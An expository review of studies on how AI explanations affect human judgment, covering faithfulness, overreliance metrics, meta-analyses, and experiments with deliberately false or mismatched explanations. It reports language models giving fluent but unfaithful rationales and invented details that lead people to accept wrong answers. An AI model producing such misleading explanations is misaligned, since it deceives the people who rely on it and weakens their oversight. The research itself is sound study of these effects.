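# Misleading AI explanations and human discernment in AI-assisted decisions

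## Recommendations, explanations and how discernment is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. Dermatologists work this way when they assess photographs of moles, as do lenders reviewing loan applications and people who ask a chatbot whether a headline is true. Many of these systems also explain their answers. Researchers first studied these explanations hoping they would help people notice when the system was wrong. Much of the later work examines whether a well-made explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected.

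Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a person who has to judge whether a film review is favourable. The review praises the special effects, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the phrases that contributed most to that label. The person looks at the review, the label and the highlights, then enters a final answer.

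The label is the recommendation, meaning the answer, prediction or advice without reasons. The highlights are the explanation, meaning anything on the screen meant to justify the recommendation, such as coloured words, a written argument, or a reasoning trace (the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer). A recommendation alone can also mislead people, so to measure the effect of the explanation, an experimenter has to show the same recommendation to some people alone and to others with its explanation, then compare the two groups.

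If the person in the example settles on "positive", they are overrelying on the AI, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. People may distrust a system and still follow it because they are in a hurry.

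### Correct, faithful, plausible, persuasive

An explanation can be good in several largely unrelated ways. It is correct if what it states is true and supports the right answer, faithful if it reports what actually produced the AI's answer, plausible if its reader finds it convincing, and persuasive if it changes what the reader decides. Plausibility and persuasiveness differ because a person can find an argument convincing and still keep their original answer, while a few words highlighted in colour can change a decision without offering any argument.

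*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example that shows how an explanation can have some of these properties without others. A language model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is believable. When "believable" was the second option, the model chose it and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. After the options were swapped, the model again chose the second, now "not believable", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and midfielders like Silva do not.

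The sentence describes an everyday event, so the first answer is right and its explanation is true. The second answer is wrong and its explanation relies on an invented rule. Both explanations read smoothly, but neither is faithful, because neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed. A reader who saw only one version could not tell that its explanation was unfaithful.

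The film review's explanation fails in the opposite way. The highlighted words all appear in the review and may well be the ones that drove the classifier, but they draw readers' attention to the praise and away from the verdict. An explanation is misleading if it moves people away from the accurate judgment, whether or not anyone intended it to. It is deceptive only if it was produced on purpose to support a false claim or discredit a true one.

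Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary with the task and the model. A person who has a minute to decide a single case is much less able than researchers to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

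### Why researchers expected explanations to help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the original hope that an explanation would help the person responsible for a decision know when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it, for instance because the reasons make no sense. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees the highlight knows that something has gone wrong, which the diagnosis alone would not have shown.

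This works only if explanations of wrong answers look worse to the reader than explanations of right ones. Fok and Weld describe two ways it can fail. A wrong recommendation can come with a credible explanation, as with the film review, leaving the reader no visible flaw to catch. Or a careful reader can spot a flaw in the explanation for a right answer and reject the answer. If a system writes equally good prose for its right and wrong answers, readers can't use the quality of the prose to tell them apart. Bansal and colleagues found something close to this in experiments, where explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

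Theory also suggests that explanations will bring only modest benefits. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in a footnote to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation adds no information to the case and the recommendation, which the person already has. A perfectly rational person who had absorbed both would decide the same way without it. The argument does not cover a chatbot that brings in outside facts, true or false. On this view, explanations can help only because real people are short of time, attention or skill, and the useful ones are those that reduce the work of checking the recommendation.

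A checkable explanation lets the reader test the recommendation with less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive overall, because the reader still has to read the rest. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, checkability matters more than faithfulness. A justification that the system made up after the fact is still useful if the reader can check it. Other designers have tried two-sided explanations, which give arguments for and against the AI's answer so that the reader at least sees the opposing case.

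### Three standards for good judgment

Calling an explanation misleading requires a standard of accurate judgment. The usual standard is the true answer, such as whether the biopsy found cancer, whether the headline was false, or which answer is correct on the exam. This standard is easy to score and does not depend on anyone's opinion. It is less reliable when the outcome is partly luck. Much of what people ask chatbots about has no true answer to compare against, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention relationship advice and career guidance as examples.

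Some researchers record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, to see whether the person then changes it. Agreement alone doesn't show this, because the person may already have held the AI's view. Ibrahim and colleagues list two measures of this kind. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice applies to numerical answers and is the share of the distance between the first answer and the AI's that a person moves. For example, someone who values a car at 10,000 euros, sees an AI estimate of 14,000 and settles on 12,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

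Changing an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation is neither good nor bad in itself, so a measure usually has to compare the person's first answer with the correct one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ended up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person stayed right, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Neither ratio includes cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and a wrong recommendation confirmed it.

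A more demanding standard is the person's better-informed judgment, which is what the same person would conclude with the relevant facts and time to check them. Nobody can observe this directly, but an experimenter can approximate it by giving some participants the evidence and ample time. The closest concept in the literature is Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance, which defines following the AI as appropriate when a person should expect it to do better than they would, regardless of the outcome.

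Fok and Weld also describe a case in which the standards give different results. Two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. We can add a loan officer who at first meant to refuse both, then read the AI's explanation and approved both. Judged by the true answer, the explanation helped her once and misled her once, although she read the same words each time and could not have told the cases apart. Judged by her own first answer, it changed her mind twice. Suppose also that a day studying the files would have convinced her that nineteen in twenty such borrowers repay, which is enough for the bank to profit. Her better-informed judgment would then be to approve both, and the explanation led her to it both times.

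For a question with a settled answer, such as whether a review is favourable, the better-informed judgment will nearly always match the true answer, which is much easier to score. Luck also averages out over many cases, so rates computed from a few hundred loans can be informative even where a verdict on one loan is not. These are fair reasons for the common practice, but researchers have not agreed on a single measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, the field's name for following good advice and resisting bad, and found three competing conceptions of it. Two of the conceptions appeared in ten studies each, and the third appeared in two.

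### Separating discernment from the acceptance threshold

An experiment compares each recommendation with the true answer and calculates two numbers for each group of participants. A is the share of right recommendations that they accept, and W is the share of wrong ones that they accept. Discernment is how well participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones, while the acceptance threshold is how readily they accept recommendations in general. Someone who accepts everything (A and W are both 100%) or rejects everything (both are 0%) shows no discernment.

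Psychologists separate discernment from the acceptance threshold with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone was present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Under this theory, each recommendation gives the person a stronger or weaker impression that it is correct. The strength of these impressions follows a bell curve for correct recommendations and another, overlapping bell curve with a lower average for wrong ones. The person accepts every recommendation whose impression is stronger than a certain level, which is the acceptance threshold. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

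Nobody can see the curves, but A and W are enough to locate them. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Fifty per cent is exactly the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Applied to A, the function gives the height of the "right" curve's centre above the bar, and applied to W it gives the same for the "wrong" curve. Subtracting one from the other removes the bar and leaves the distance between the centres:

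d' = z(A) − z(W)

A d' of 0 means no discernment. A separate measure, c = −½[z(A) + z(W)], gives a person's threshold for accepting recommendations, and a lower c means they accept them more readily.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. They counted only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. People took up right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Put into the formula, these averages give a d' of about 0.43, with a bar on the reluctant side. These figures aren't directly comparable with A and W as defined above, which count every case, including the many in which the person would have given the AI's answer unprompted. A and W therefore come out higher and partly reflect what people already knew. If people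 are randomly assigned to see an explanation or not, the two groups will have about the same prior knowledge, so their A and W can still be compared.

Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction in a different way, prompted by a contradiction in published experiments. People with an AI's help often scored below the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of the loss attributed to their errors came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they followed it too much. Guo and colleagues compare real participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information. They calculate the best score this decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between that score and the decision-maker's best score without this restriction is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom.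 The rest of the participants' shortfall comes from following it on the wrong cases. This resolves the contradiction, because people can accept too few recommendations overall and still accept the wrong ones.

### What team accuracy leaves out

Most readers of an experiment will look first for team accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. For a task with two options it follows directly from A and W. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. The person ends up right by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one, which leaves only the right option:

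accuracy = pA + (1 − p)(1 − W)

With more than two options, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong answer. The formula then uses error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects in favour of the right answer, in place of 1 − W. Fok and Weld give an extreme example, a picture-sorting task with 1,000 categories and an AI that is right 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise sort the picture themselves. Avery is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI. Blake is 50% accurate alone and reaches 55%.

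Suppose people doing a two-option task accept 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and an explanation raises these rates to 90% and 67%. Discernment, measured by d', is 0.84 both before the explanation (0.84 − 0) and after it (1.28 − 0.44). But c falls from −0.42 to −0.86, which means people have become more willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

The explanation's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. The explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when the recommendation is right and lowers it by 17 when the recommendation is wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 74% to 78.6% if the AI is right 80% of the time, but falls from 65% to 61.5% if it is right half the time. The two effects cancel when the AI is right about 63% of the time.

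By contrast, an explanation that helps people tell the cases apart might move A only slightly, to 82%, and lower W to 35%.

| | A | W | d' | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 74% | 65% |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 67% | 0.84 | 78.6% | 61.5% |
| Explanation that informs | 82% | 35% | 1.30 | 78.6% | 73.5% |

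With the better AI, the two explanations produce the same accuracy to the decimal.

The measure d' has its own weakness, since it assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. A researcher who instead subtracted W from A would conclude that the persuading explanation had damaged discernment, because the gap shrinks from 30 points to 23. One pair of percentages is not enough to tell which reading is right. It is safest to look at A and W before any summary of them.

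Team accuracy alone cannot show whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and illustrate it with an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy, but they also made people follow the AI more often, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. When an AI is right that often, following it more, whether or not its advice is correct, can be enough to raise team accuracy.

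Accuracy can also barely change while judges catch far fewer errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report all the quantities needed to show this, although their judges were AI models, so the result is not direct evidence about people. Fourteen models had to accept or reject answers to questions about images. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and about 29% with plausible explanations. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also accepted more of the right answers. The acceptance threshold shifted, while d' showed no clear change.

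The same arithmetic applies to the older studies that made explanations look promising. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI was considerably more accurate than the people it advised. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Almost anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

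## What an explanation adds to a bare recommendation

A wrong recommendation can mislead people even when it comes without reasons. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

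The researchers picked details that people seldom describe in writing, because a language model trained mainly on online text tends to invent an answer when the text doesn't contain one. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, some participants could put each question to the live model. It failed to reply to about one request in ten, so for the later experiments the researchers took three of its recorded answers to each question and showed one at random. One or two of the 18 recorded answers match the researchers' answer key (the turtle in *Momo* is green, as the model answered), and the rest are wrong.

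Most of these answers run to a sentence or two and include invented details, so they aren't quite bare recommendations. In one, Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, has a female capuchin monkey as a pet, but in the film she has a cat. Hardly any of the answers offer an argument, though, so the experiments come close to measuring the effect of wrong advice by itself.

Studies 1a and 1b compared people who could consult the AI with people who could not. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants had to ask for the AI's answer except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically beside every question. The table gives the average share of questions people declined to answer and the share they got right.

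| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know. That alone would have produced more wrong answers, but they also gave fewer correct ones. Among unpaid participants in Study 4, wrong answers rose from 38% of the total to 92%. About 33 points of that rise match the fall in declined questions, and the other 20 match the fall in correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the advice must have replaced some correct answers people would otherwise have given.

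People also felt surer of themselves. Study 2 asked participants after each question how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people who could consult the AI, although the second group was right only about a third as often. (The confidence question may itself have encouraged guessing, which would explain why so few people in this study declined to answer.)

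Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants were more careful, asking for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, against 5.4 for unpaid participants, and on 4.5 against 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies, participants with access to the AI also got more answers right when money was at stake. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. In Study 4, the averages imply that a paid participant lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it.

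AI advice did not detectably weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline questions in any of the three studies, though the researchers had predicted it would. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. Payment and AI advice seem to have had largely independent effects, with AI advice having by far the larger one.

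The participants had no way of knowing that the tool was almost always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues are too quick to conclude from its errors that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. When the researchers put the questions to three leading models of July 2026, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other five. Someone used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer. But paid participants, who got the same advice as unpaid ones, used it less and did better, so at least some of the unpaid participants' deference was avoidable.

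Nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so they can't show how well people tell good advice from bad. No group saw a fuller explanation, either. The experiments do show that a wrong answer can greatly reduce people's accuracy without one. In conditions like those of Study 4, an explanation could hardly have made accuracy much worse, but it might have given people a reason to doubt the answer.

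### An AI about as accurate as its users

When Bansal and colleagues tested that hope in 2021, the published evidence seemed to favour explanations. Several experiments had found that people decided more accurately with an AI that gave explanations than alone. In one, people judging the nutritional content of meals were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with help, but the AI by itself was right 75% of the time. In another, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, while the AI by itself was off by $200,000.

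In every study that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, as with the fake hotel reviews, the AI did better alone than with a person, so persuading people to copy it was enough to raise their accuracy. An AI that is much stronger than the person also makes few mistakes that the person can catch.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI that was about as accurate as its users. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In pilot tests, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews, so the researchers selected 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time. The third task had 20 logic questions from practice material for the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People scored 67% on this task in the pilot, and the AI scored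 65%. About 100 participants were assigned to each combination of task and type of help.

The payment scheme discouraged blindly copying the AI. On the reviews, participants earned a little for every correct decision and a larger bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90% or 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so always following it wouldn't earn the bonus. Participants also learned after each item whether they had been right, so they could notice when the AI failed.

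Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to better match how often the AI was right. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation. For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's label. The researchers produced the highlights with LIME, a program that estimates each word's influence by removing words and recording how the AI's output changes.

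A second kind of explanation also highlighted, in a different colour, the words that supported the opposite label. In a pilot, this had seemed to cause less overreliance than highlighting only the words for the AI's label. A third kind, called adaptive, highlighted both sets of words when the AI's confidence was below about 89%, and otherwise only those for the AI's label. To find out whether better explanations would do more, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrases by hand for another adaptive version.

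No software available to the researchers could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer in 2021. One researcher instead condensed the explanations of the correct answers in a preparation book to at most two sentences each. The book didn't defend the wrong answers, so the researcher wrote arguments for those in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, its recommendation thus came with an argument about as polished as the ones for right answers. (Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reused these expert explanations with newer AI recommendations.)

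The next table shows how accurate people were with each kind of help. The figures for people are approximate and come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
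| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus reasons for the top two answers | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, plus adaptive explanation by software | 88% | 92% | – |
| The same, plus adaptive explanation by an expert | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

People with AI help did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone, a result the earlier studies had not found. But the AI's answer and confidence score accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The explanations raised or lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and none was significantly better than the confidence score.

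The results look different when split by whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This would happen if the explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same type of explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong.

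Bansal and colleagues suggest that the exception arose because the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see that it was wrong and learn to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on the book task reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. This reason is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. They also report no significance tests for the split between right and wrong recommendations. Their general conclusion, that explanations increase acceptance whether or not the AI is right, is therefore somewhat stronger than the results for the individual tasks support.

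Overall accuracy was a poor measure of these changes. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the reviews it got right is enough to cancel a loss of five points on those it got wrong.

The adaptive explanations came closest to what the researchers wanted. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about. When people saw arguments for both sides on these reviews, they agreed with the AI less often. But the AI was right on the other 18, so people who doubted it more could also reject correct answers. Accuracy did not rise significantly.

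Making the explanations more convincing didn't help either. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the expert's adaptive explanations useful, against 38% for the software's version, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. People may have just liked the expert's explanations more. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI, only 17 of those who had seen explanations, about 5%, mentioned using them to check its reasoning. More mentioned using the highlights to skim the text.

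This was a demanding test of explanations, because the comparison group could already use the AI's confidence score to spot doubtful cases. The experiment found that an explanation can be popular and persuasive and still add almost nothing to a simpler signal. It doesn't show what the same highlights would have added to an answer with no confidence score.

### The average effect across studies

Far more experiments are available now. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) All the experiments compared separate groups of people on tasks where a decision is either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, because what people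 learn under one condition can affect how they do under the next.

Since the tasks differ in difficulty, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among participants. The analysis made two comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
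| AI with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so the first difference would be about six points of accuracy and the second about one. Most of the benefit of an AI that explains its answers thus seems to come from the answers rather than the explanations.

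The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, since the people who received them also received the AI's recommendations. The second comparison is the relevant one, though "AI alone" sometimes included a confidence score. Its results varied moderately from study to study. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, most of this variation disappeared and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. The small benefit therefore doesn't depend on a few extreme results.

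The benefit may depend on weaker studies, however. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, the danger that a flaw in its design or reporting distorted the result. For example, some researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups, or had excluded participants after the experiment began. In the comparison with AI alone, the average benefit was 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

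Only four studies in the whole collection had a high risk of bias, so the last of these figures rests on little evidence. But leaving them out lowers the overall benefit to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which now includes zero. In the comparison with no help, by contrast, studies with a low risk of bias showed a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). The evidence that AI help improves accuracy is therefore much firmer than the evidence that explanations improve it further.

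Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature-based explanations, such as highlighted words, show which parts of a case influenced the AI. Example-based explanations show similar cases, and counterfactual explanations describe a small change that would have led to a different answer. Compared with AI alone, the average effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones. These differences weren't statistically significant.

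That is weak evidence that the types are equally good. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactual explanations and from −0.14 to 0.27 for example-based ones, so either type could be appreciably helpful or harmful. Haag suggests that the match between explanation and task matters more than the type. For example, an explanation that has the reader imagine a different case may suit someone who is learning but only slow down someone who has to sort comments quickly. The meta-analysis doesn't test this directly.

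None of the three types is a free-form written argument like those chatbots now produce. Haag included the software-generated explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues but left out the ones by experts. The averages mostly describe older kinds of explanation and can't show what effect a fluent paragraph has.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, from 2022, included only nine articles. It found a difference of 0.07 between AI with explanations and AI alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The later meta-analysis included three times as many articles and produced a more precise estimate of nearly the same size.

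### When the AI is wrong

Haag averaged accuracy across all decisions, whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong, so two explanations can contribute similar gains for quite different reasons. For example, in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals, showing people similar meals improved their decisions and helped them notice when the AI was wrong. Similar examples also improved accuracy when Chiaburu and colleagues had people identify species of wild bees, but according to Haag, the participants tended to trust the AI blindly when they saw the examples. Both articles count in favour of explanations, but only the one by Buçinca and colleagues gives a reason to expect better judgment when the AI is wrong.

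An average effect near zero can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Carton and colleagues asked participants to identify toxic comments online. Accuracy was about 52% both with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. But according to Schemmer and colleagues' account of the study, people who saw explanations tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, a difference that would matter to a forum moderator.

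The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues usefully separates the results for right and wrong recommendations. Written explanations raised the share of right recommendations that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong recommendations that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

In the same experiment, some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. The extra information again made people follow more of the right recommendations (74.7% instead of 69.8%). It also made them override fewer of the wrong ones (35.8% instead of 41.9%), and this time the drop was statistically significant. Team accuracy was still about two points higher, but that difference was not significant.

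The separate figures are also less precise for wrong recommendations, where they matter most, because an AI that is usually right gives people few chances to catch an error. Each of Mishra's participants judged 16 cars and saw about four wrong recommendations, while each person in the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues saw eight. With so few errors per person, researchers can be sure that an explanation changed people's behaviour only if the change is large. Measuring the effect well takes either many more participants or an AI that is wrong more often than people would accept in practice.

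## Wrong explanations attached to right recommendations

A researcher can find out how much the quality of an explanation matters by keeping the recommendation right and making only the explanation wrong. Comparing a recommendation with and without its explanation doesn't show this.

### The four combinations

Suppose an AI has to name the style of a symmetrical brick house from the Georgian period. It might answer "Georgian" and point to the symmetry, which is typical of the style. Or it might answer "Georgian" but cite the curved window over the door, claiming that Georgian architects loved flowing, irregular lines. The second answer is also correct, but its explanation is false. The AI might also wrongly answer "Art Deco" and either truthfully say that this style favours strong vertical lines or falsely claim that plain symmetrical brickwork is typical of it.

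Researchers call an explanation correct if it fits the answer the AI gave, even when that answer is wrong. For wrong recommendations, "matching" and "mismatched" are clearer terms, since a matching explanation makes a coherent case for the wrong answer. Neither term refers to faithfulness. Reasoning traces can also be unfaithful, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

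Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, sorted earlier studies into the four combinations:

| | Matching explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 10 studies | 3 studies |
| Wrong recommendation | 11 studies | 4 studies |

Two studies appear in both rows of the right-hand column, so only five had tested mismatched explanations. One likely reason there are so few is that AI systems seldom give bad reasons for good answers. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well language models check Chinese misinformation, 91.2% of flawed explanations came with wrong conclusions and 8.8% with right ones. Researchers who show participants unedited AI output will therefore see few right answers with wrong reasons, and have to create them on purpose.

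### Right labels with false reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues did this with photographs of Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings, three styles that share features and are easy to confuse. The 160 participants first read a short, accurate description of each style. They then classified six photographs alone, twelve with whatever help their group received, and another six alone, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI's labels were always right. One group of 40 had no AI, a second saw only the label, a third saw the label with a right explanation, and a fourth saw it with a wrong one.

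OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each up to three sentences long. For the wrong ones, the researchers told the model that they were studying how false explanations mislead people, and asked it to use real elements of the photograph but give reasons that didn't fit its own answer. These explanations attributed the features of one style to another, but mentioned only things visible in the photograph, so looking at it would not reveal the error. They gave false reasons for a correct answer, whereas deliberately false explanations of news headlines push readers towards a wrong verdict. Participants could reopen the accurate descriptions at any time during the main task.

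The table shows each group's average accuracy and, in the last column, a score for how well people could describe the styles at the end. The figures for the first six photographs are calculated from the reported final scores and gains.

| | First six, alone | Twelve with help | Last six, alone | Describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
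| Label and right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI was always right, accuracy with its help is the share of recommendations that people accepted. People who saw wrong explanations accepted 6.5 percentage points fewer recommendations than people who saw right ones, a statistically significant difference. But they accepted only 1.9 points fewer than people who saw the label alone, which is less than a quarter of a photograph out of twelve and could easily be due to chance. Wrong explanations therefore hardly stopped people from accepting right recommendations. They also didn't seem to make people suspicious of the AI. Average trust in it was 47%, compared with 49% with right explanations and 45% with the label alone.

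The researchers mainly wanted to know how well people could do the task once the AI was gone. They call this ability procedural knowledge and measured it by accuracy on the last six photographs, where guessing would score 33%. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points below people who had seen right ones. The p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, was .085, above the usual limit of .05. In the preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) called this difference significant and counted it as support for their hypothesis. In the published article, they report the same p-value but conclude that the data do not support the hypothesis, although they still refer to impaired procedural knowledge in the abstract.

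Even the 9.2-point gap overstates the effect, because the group with right explanations was already 6.7 points ahead on the first six photographs, before anyone saw the AI. Random assignment often produces gaps of this size in groups of 40, and the starting scores did not differ significantly. But the two groups' improvement from the first test to the last differed by only 2.5 points. People with wrong explanations improved by about 11 points, while people without AI got slightly worse. The people with wrong explanations apparently learned something from seeing twelve correctly labelled buildings, despite the false reasons.

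The claim that people picked up flawed reasoning from correct advice rests on the scores in the last column. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded their answers from 0 to 5 against the accurate descriptions. Its grades agreed fairly well with two human raters' grades. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the label (p = .046). Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups.

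This is some evidence of harm, but the grade doesn't distinguish between believing something false and knowing little. Someone who writes that Art Deco is known for flowing, natural shapes can get the same low mark as someone who writes almost nothing. People could also get a higher grade by remembering the text that everyone read at the start. One participant with a high score repeated much of it nearly word for word. To show that the explanations caused false beliefs, the researchers would have had to count how often people repeated the specific false claims they had read.

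### All four combinations in one experiment

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested every combination with 136 people identifying birds. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, describes the same task and number of participants, so the two probably report the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

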